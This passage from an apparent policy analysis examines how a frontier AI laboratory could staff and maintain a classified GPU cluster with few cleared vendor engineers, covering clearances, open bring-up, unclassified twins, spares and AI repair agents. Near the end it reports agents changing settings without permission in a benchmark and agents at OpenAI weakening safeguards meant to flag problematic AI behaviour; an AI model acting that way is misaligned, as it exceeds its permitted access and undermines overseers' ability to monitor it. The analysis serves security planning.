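Moves between departments are less predictable. The council's two-day figure, for example, doesn't cover moves to the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories with the most experience of cleared vendor engineers. GAO says that several problems limit agencies' ability to honour one another's clearances, and it made eight recommendations in January 2024 after a survey of 31 agencies and 600 contractors. Of the contractors, 293 replied, and GAO doesn't treat their answers as representative of all contractors.

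An unresolved alert can also stop a transfer. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors told DCSA that some employees with open alerts still work in trusted positions but can't move to a new contract or special access programme until someone resolves the alert. DCSA has given no deadline for resolving these alerts, so a vendor whose chosen specialist is blocked this way can't rely on the two-day average.

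Integrators, the companies that assemble and run computer systems for government customers, are the quickest source of cleared staff. GDIT has 30,000 employees and works for every major US agency. Its engineer in McLean installs firmware, monitors the machines, tunes their performance and traces software faults. That covers most of the day-to-day work a frontier laboratory would want from a resident engineer. HPE's teams at Los Alamos and Livermore do similar work on HPE machines.

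An integrator's engineer is still not a vendor engineer. The job in the GDIT notice includes passing problems on to hardware support and working with service personnel when necessary. A cleared integrator could therefore fill the repair posts in the staffing model, but only the part's manufacturer could fill most of the specialist posts.

There is little public evidence about the vendors' own cleared support, and it comes mostly from job notices such as HPE's and NVIDIA's. The numbers of cleared support engineers at NVIDIA, HPE, Dell, Cisco and Arista are not public. A contract that promises support from US citizens would solve only part of the problem, since a citizen without a clearance still needs an escort.

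The government could also move vendor engineers to the front of the queue. Even 950 extra cases would be less than 1% of DCSA's pending investigations, so they would hardly delay anyone else. If initiation and adjudication took two weeks each, and the investigation took the 60 days that most need, the whole process would take about 90 days. Priority would help least with complicated cases, because investigators can't make a foreign records office reply sooner.

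### Where a shortage is most likely

A running site could need as few as five cleared vendor engineers, and the middle estimate is 20. The claim that clusters need many of them is therefore the weakest part of the pessimist's argument. The other difficulties are much easier to overcome when the number is this small, because a vendor can fill 20 positions by hiring people who already have clearances, paying them well and asking the government to speed up clearances for the rest.

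The claim about time is much stronger, especially for the first cluster that the government classifies. Suppose it decides on 1 January to classify a cluster that will receive its racks on 1 July. In the middle case, the vendors need 60 people for bring-up and 20 residents. If they submit all 80 names at once, the average Top Secret case would end around the start of September, two months after the racks arrive. The slowest tenth, or eight people, would wait about 19 months, with investigations taking 430 days.

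The site could still open on time. An integrator could supply many of the resident engineers, and some vendor engineers might receive temporary eligibility. The rest of the bring-up team could work under escort before any weights or classified data arrived.

Network specialists would be the hardest to find. Staffing one networking post at each of five sites would take 25 people. They would have to be US citizens, know the firmware of the newest cards and switches, and be willing to spend much of their time waiting for faults. NVIDIA has thousands of people working on its networking products, but a large share of them are in Israel. Even if 25 of those in the United States met these conditions, NVIDIA's product teams would be reluctant to give them up.

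## Ways to need fewer vendor engineers inside the boundary

If vendors can't spare enough cleared specialists, a laboratory can try to need fewer of them. The laboratory can have some of the vendors' work finished before the boundary closes or moved to another machine. Its own staff, and perhaps AI agents, can take over part of the rest.

### Bring-up before the boundary closes

In the middle staffing estimate, 60 of the 80 cleared vendor engineers at a site are there only for bring-up. If protected data arrives only after bring-up is over, those 60 don't need clearances.

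Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) opened its El Capitan supercomputer this way. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) gives the dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March to May 2024 | Servers arrive and HPE's staff install them |
| June 2024 | Administrators get access, and the first users follow on an unclassified network |
| October 2024 | The laboratory accepts the machine |
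| March 2025 | The machine moves to the classified environment |

Before the move, HPE had to complete its benchmarks on site, and at least three unclassified programs had to work. One of them, a wind tunnel simulation, ran on 4,096 servers at once. ServeTheHome, a computer hardware website, was still able to see the machine shortly before its classified work began.

Livermore planned to start the move on 17 March 2025. England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) warned users in *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting* that no data on the file system would be preserved. Staff would then check the machine with a few friendly users. They also hoped to finish runs for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, by 15 April, so they evidently expected a usable machine within about four weeks. Full production was planned for September. The plan also listed vendor tasks for after the move, and HPE presumably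 gave these to its cleared staff at Livermore.

Leaving a 100,000-GPU cluster idle for four weeks would cost a frontier laboratory about $350 million, at $12.5 million a day, compared with about $3 billion for the 243 days that an average Top Secret case takes. The laboratory could also submit its resident engineers' names when the racks arrive, so that some clearances are granted before the boundary closes.

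The vendors would have to test the cluster without the laboratory's secrets. They could train an openly published model of similar size on public data, which would exercise the GPUs, fabric and storage. But a frontier laboratory may want to protect its training code as well as its weights, and faults that only this code triggers would first appear after the vendors had left.

Ordinary testing also misses many faults that pass from one layer of the system to another. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 72,550 repair tickets from one AI platform over four years. It divides the platform into four layers: hardware, firmware, management software, and the software that schedules jobs and repairs. In 49% of the tickets, the fault crossed between layers. Tickets that involved all four layers took an average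 of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one.

They then mapped the paths by which a fault in one component can affect another. A plan of 233 tests for this platform covered 20.6% of the paths, and one of 384 tests for a newer platform covered 25.0%. When they chose each test according to what earlier tests had missed, they covered every path within 12 rounds. Most of that result comes from simulation, and they confirmed only four paths on real hardware. Still, a laboratory could use the method before closing the boundary, when a fault that takes five weeks to resolve is much easier to investigate.

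#### Hidden tampering

An uncleared engineer who worked on the machine in the open phase could have left something in it. Inspecting a sample of servers is a weak defence. If inspectors take apart 500 of 12,500 servers (4%) and recognise every alteration they see, their chance of finding at least one of *k* altered servers is about 1 − 0.96^*k*. That is 98% for 100 altered servers and 34% for ten, but only 4% for one, so an attacker who needs to alter only a single network card would probably go undetected.

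Staff can reload the firmware on every machine and compare each accelerator's signed start-up record with the expected one. They can also film every rack during bring-up, because the SL5 draft's ban on cameras applies only once the room is a Red Zone. None of this would reliably expose an extra chip inside a network card. The air gap would keep such a chip from sending the weights out over the internet, but the chip could still corrupt a training run.

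#### Hardware upgrades

Once the cluster holds model weights, uncleared engineers can't install the next generation of racks beside it. The laboratory can instead have them install and start up the new racks in a separate building, then inspect the racks and close that building to uncleared people. The final tests connect the old and new hardware, so they still have to take place inside the boundary.

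Those tests can reveal new problems even if both halves work well. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

Reopening a closed cluster is harder than closing it. Before reopening it, the laboratory would have to remove the weights and treat every component with permanent memory as if it might still hold protected data. A laboratory that buys each new generation of hardware would therefore need new space, or a long shutdown, about once a year.

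### A smaller unclassified twin

A twin is a smaller cluster outside the boundary with the same parts and firmware as the protected one. When a fault appears inside, a cleared operator sends out a short description of it. The vendor's engineers try to reproduce the fault on the twin, where they have administrator rights, their own tools and a connection to their colleagues. If they find a fix, the laboratory tests it on the twin, signs it and carries it in.

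Livermore has such a pair in El Capitan and Tuolumne. Data Center Dynamics' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to get 200 petaflops Tuolumne supercomputer* describes Tuolumne as El Capitan's unclassified companion. LLNL's *Using El Capitan Systems* says Tuolumne is a tenth of El Capitan's size.

Before either machine arrived, Livermore had also installed three similar early-access systems of one rack each. According to LLNL's *CORAL-2 EAS-3 Deployment (Level-2 Milestone 7907)*, the lab put one on its Restricted Zone, one on its Collaboration Zone, and one on a network for Secret Restricted Data. At Los Alamos, Mission and Vision may become another pair, since both will use Vera Rubin chips and only Mission is for the nuclear stockpile.

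Livermore used the early systems to prepare software. No public account describes HPE or AMD using an open machine to reproduce a fault from the classified side. The arrangement would allow this, but how well it works can only be inferred.

The twin has to match the protected cluster closely. LLNL's *The Road to El Capitan* calls Frontier, at Oak Ridge, a sibling of El Capitan but stresses that the two designs differ. A vendor couldn't count on Frontier to reproduce a fault in El Capitan's chips. The laboratory would also have to update the twin whenever it changed the protected cluster, or engineers could spend days investigating a difference between the two.

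#### What a twin would save

If eight rounds of the earlier ten-round diagnosis with reviewed exports could move to the twin, at 15 minutes each, the diagnosis would take just over two days instead of ten. For a fault that slows a 100,000-GPU cluster by 10%, that would save about $9.9 million.

A twin of 1,000 GPUs would cost about $46 million a year at $125 per GPU per day, so it would break even at about five such faults a year. The laboratory could use the twin for unprotected research and interrupt that work when a vendor needed it.

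#### Faults that a twin misses

A twin cluster won't reproduce faults caused by a worn cable or a damaged GPU inside the boundary. Random faults will also be rarer on a small twin. If a fault occurs once a day somewhere among 100,000 GPUs, a twin of 1,000 GPUs would show it about once every 100 days.

Other faults appear only above a certain size. The Korean cluster's storage problem appeared at 60 servers, after tests on two to four servers had missed it. Lablup also reports that training throughput on that cluster fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267 when the developers went from 16 servers to 60. The slow setting on NVIDIA's GB300 cluster appeared at 512 GPUs. A twin of 1,000 GPUs would have been large enough to show all three problems.

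The twin would have been far too small to reproduce Meta's connection delays. El Capitan had a similar problem. When a program starts on thousands of servers, they can all search the shared file system for the same files and overwhelm it. LeGendre and Bertsch describe how Livermore's staff dealt with this by copying the files to storage near each server. A laboratory with only a small twin might not see such a problem until it ran the full cluster, so the twin works best alongside full-size tests before the boundary closes.

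### Spare parts and whole-tray swaps

With enough spares on site, a technician can replace a whole tray without knowing which component in it failed. The operator needs both working servers already connected to the cluster, so that the job can continue within minutes, and parts on the shelf, so that technicians can repair the failed server later.

The Korean cluster kept three of its 63 servers as connected spares. Meta keeps some GPUs on standby because getting replacements from its general pool can take up to five minutes.

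The shelf stock can be fairly small. If one in ten of the 250 monthly server crashes estimated for a 100,000-GPU cluster needs a new server, the site would use 25 a month on average. If failures are independent and the site restocks to 40 each month, it would run out about once in 500 months. Failures are not independent when they come from a bad production batch or a firmware defect, which can make many servers fail together.

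#### Parts that can't leave

At a commercial site, the maker can take back a failed part, repair or exchange it, and study what went wrong. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* lists sending a server back to IBM among the remedies used on one AMD cluster. At a secured site, drives and boards with permanent memory may have to stay, as Livermore's rules on returned hardware show.

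Keeping everything would be expensive. Assuming a server with eight GPUs costs $400,000, replacing 300 a year would cost $120 million, about as much as leaving the whole cluster idle for ten days. The true cost should be lower, because most failed servers contain many good parts, such as GPUs and power supplies, that technicians could use in other repairs.

The laboratory can reduce the problem when it orders the hardware by choosing servers that start over the network and have no drives. It can also ask for a statement of volatility, in which the maker lists the memory in each component and explains how to erase it. Security staff could then decide in advance which parts may leave. The contract should specify who pays for a part that the site keeps, since a warranty may require its return.

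Swapping parts doesn't help if the replacement has the same defect, as with the faulty drive firmware at Meta. A site could still let the vendor examine failed boards by inviting a cleared specialist to study several in one visit, but some tests need equipment that only the chip maker has.

### The laboratory's own specialists

A laboratory can hire people who know the hardware and clear or vet them itself. These employees could do many of the vendors' repairs. On the AMD cluster, staff dealt with a common kind of network error by restarting the card or port, or by cleaning or replacing the transceiver. A trained technician can do this without the card's design documents.

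Staff with more skill can build their own diagnostic tools. Salpekar and colleagues describe a program that collects data from every GPU and works out which ones the others are waiting for. An analysis takes less than five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers tested the program by injecting about 1,500 failures into jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the rest, it narrowed the search to a few servers.

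They also look for GPUs that silently compute wrong results. They run the same training steps on a server several times, with every source of randomness removed. If the results differ, the server is suspect. Neither tool requires a vendor engineer, but *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, also from Meta, reports that engineers may still need hours or days to find and isolate a bad machine.

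Former vendor engineers are especially useful recruits because they know how a product behaves when it fails and whom to ask about it. But they lose access to the vendor's source code and bug database when they leave, and they are still bound by confidentiality agreements. Their knowledge also becomes dated as a new generation of chips arrives each year. The laboratory could keep its staff current by having them work beside the vendor's team during an open bring-up, then sending them inside when the boundary closes.

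Eligibility is a bigger obstacle than pay, as it is with the vendors' resident engineers. At a government-classified site, the laboratory's own recruits need the same clearances as vendor engineers and wait just as long for them. But the laboratory chooses whom to hire and can keep them for years, while a vendor may want its best engineers back.

Closed firmware remains a problem for in-house staff. A vendor might agree to place a copy of its source code inside the boundary, which would help staff diagnose a defect. But under the SL5 draft's rule on signed firmware, even if staff wrote a correct fix, they would still have to wait for the vendor to approve and sign it.

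### Chips whose designer runs the cluster

Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), installs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them, so the chip designers and cluster operators work for the same company. Google can bring a chip designer inside the boundary without having another company sponsored and reviewed for foreign ownership. It can also give that designer the full logs without negotiating what an outside vendor may see.

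The designers still need clearances or private vetting. Google also buys memory, optical parts, storage and cooling equipment from others, and Broadcom helps it develop the TPUs. No public data compares the vendor support that TPU and GPU clusters need, so the size of the reduction in vendor engineers is unknown.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon designs the chips and runs the data centres, while Anthropic owns the models. Anthropic announced in 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level code for Trainium and working with Amazon's designers on later versions, so the expertise is spread over two companies. If Anthropic's weights were behind a secured boundary in an Amazon building, Amazon would both repair the chips and control the building, but its staff would still be outsiders with respect to the weights.

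Even so, this has advantages over a cluster built from several vendors' parts. Amazon can send a fault from the machine room to the chip's designers without involving another company. It also runs sites for US intelligence agencies, so it already employs cleared data-centre staff. Anthropic would need a clear agreement on who may enter, who may read a server's memory and who investigates a suspected theft.

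A laboratory that rents TPUs from Google would need a similar agreement, because the chip designers work for Google rather than the laboratory. Moving from NVIDIA chips to either alternative would also mean rewriting and retuning low-level code. If one company both designs and operates the hardware, a spy inside it could have access to both the design and the machine, so the laboratory would need a way to check the company's work.

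### Automated recovery and AI agents

Software can handle some failures without an engineer, though restarting a job doesn't repair anything. On the Korean cluster, a scheduler automatically restarted failed training jobs, and moved a job to a spare server if an error code required a hardware reset. Lablup counted 12 sequences of automatic retries, totaling 73 attempts. A third of the sequences succeeded, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery, and median downtime fell from 3.3 hours to 1.9. But the sample is small, and the jobs that staff restarted by hand may have had harder faults.

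NVIDIA sells a product called Mission Control for the same purpose. NVIDIA's *We get a failure roughly every three hours* (2026) claims that the software detects anomalies, isolates bad servers and restarts jobs with "zero manual intervention", cutting recovery from hours to minutes. NVIDIA gives no measurements from a customer's cluster to support these claims. A server that Mission Control has isolated may still need a technician.

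AI agents could go further by reading the full logs, forming theories and running tests. An agent inside the boundary could run its model on the laboratory's own GPUs, so nothing would have to pass an export review. It could work at any hour and search a local copy of the vendor's manuals. It might also draft the short fault description for the operator to send to the vendor, which a reviewer would still have to approve.

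#### How well agents perform

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without human help, had a success rate of 79% on research tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% on those that involved writing code that runs and serves models. The estimates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

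The 79% is encouraging for the first step of failure triage, noticing that something is wrong, but it doesn't mean that agents can repair 79% of hardware faults. Given the 25%, they may struggle when the repair requires new code for a complicated system.

Systems for large clusters already use agents in a limited way. *ARGUS* (2026), a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, finds anomalies automatically but relies on engineers to confirm the cause. In early trials, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. *SIGMA* (2025) describes agents that look for faults on newly introduced accelerators, where vendor help is usually most valuable. One agent gathers evidence, and another checks the reasoning and asks for more if the evidence is ambiguous. Their final diagnosis is treated as a hypothesis until someone verifies it.

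In independent tests, agents that also make the repairs often fail. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to fix faults in working copies of business software, such as a chat service. To pass, an agent had to restore the service while traffic continued, make a repair that survived a restart, and change nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

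Of 3,000 attempts, 1,948 failed, and in 448 of those the agent changed a setting without permission. Only 59% of the attempts that included every step of the correct repair passed. Many agents stopped before the service had recovered, and others made further changes that undid their own work. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference.

Agents seem weaker at faults in the lower layers, which matter most on a GPU cluster. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated disk fault that made a server's reads fail some of the time. Every agent given this problem blamed the application, and none suggested checking the disk. One agent, Claude Code, correctly diagnosed and fixed 60.8% of problems taken from older tests but only 28.2% of new kinds of failure. With unrelated disturbances added, the figures were 52.0% and 48.7%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.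 The study included only 13 problems of the new kinds, and newer models have since overtaken the early-2026 ones it used.

The results in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) support the same conclusion. OpenAI's Codex agent scored 81.4% at finding faults in individual services and 63.6% at finding faults in whole machines, though only 11 of the 90 cases involved whole machines.

All three tests used ordinary server software, so they are indirect evidence about training clusters. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and Yous (2026) injected faults into a GPU system that serves a language model and found that existing tools for tracing the causes of web service failures didn't transfer to it. Before relying on an agent, operators should test it on their own hardware, perhaps on the twin.

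#### The privileges an agent needs

An AI agent that diagnoses and repairs a cluster needs much the same privileges as the vendor engineer it replaces, because it has to read logs, inspect memory, restart servers and change settings. If the laboratory won't give those privileges to an uncleared engineer under escort, it needs a good reason to give them to software whose behaviour it can't fully predict. EconoTimes reports that agents misused access to a laboratory's own systems in 2026, including two at OpenAI that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

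The laboratory can limit the danger by separating diagnosis from repair. An agent with read-only access could identify the suspect server and propose a fix for a cleared operator to approve. For routine faults, the laboratory could let the agent carry out a short list of actions, such as taking a server out of the job. The operator must understand the proposal, or the arrangement would have the same weakness as Microsoft's digital escorts. Read-only access doesn't protect secrets if the agent can read model weights in a server's memory and send messages elsewhere.

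Automated repairs can also interfere with one another. Kulkarni and colleagues cite an analysis of hundreds of cloud outages that found automated responses caused about 30% of cascading failures. An agent that restarts a server while another program is moving its job could turn a small fault into a large one. An agent that writes a new diagnostic script for each fault would also break the SL5 draft's rule against untested and unsigned software in a Weight Enclave.

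### Which faults each option covers

The options help most with faults that operators can fix themselves and faults that need a spare part. Only some help with faults that need the vendor's source code or design knowledge.

| Option | Operator-fixable faults | Spare-part faults | Vendor-only faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bring-up | Finds bad settings early | Weeds out weak parts during burn-in | Gives vendors full access, but only until the boundary closes |
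| Unclassified twin | Lets staff test settings and procedures | Little help, because the bad part is on the other machine | Useful if the fault appears at small scale |
| Spares and tray swaps | Keep the job running | Cover most single-server faults | Fail if the spare has the same defect |
| In-house specialists | Cover nearly all | Cover most, with training and parts | Can diagnose some, but can't sign new firmware |
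| Chips run by their designer | Little change | Simplify the supply of accelerators | Cover the designer's own chips and firmware |
| AI agents | Promising for routine faults, with limits on their access | Can name the suspect part, but a person has to fit it | Can collect evidence for the vendor |

In the middle staffing estimate, an open bring-up would remove the need to clear the 60 engineers on the bring-up team. Trained in-house technicians with a good stock of spares could replace the ten vendor engineers in the repair posts. That would leave ten engineers in the specialist posts, and a twin might let some of them work outside the boundary.

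The remaining specialists would mostly handle faults that only the vendor can resolve and that first appear at full scale, after the boundary has closed. A small twin can't reproduce such a fault, a spare may have the same defect, and the laboratory's own staff can't sign a firmware fix. Unless the chip's designer already runs the cluster, the operator would have to use a cleared vendor specialist or accept a slower diagnosis from outside.
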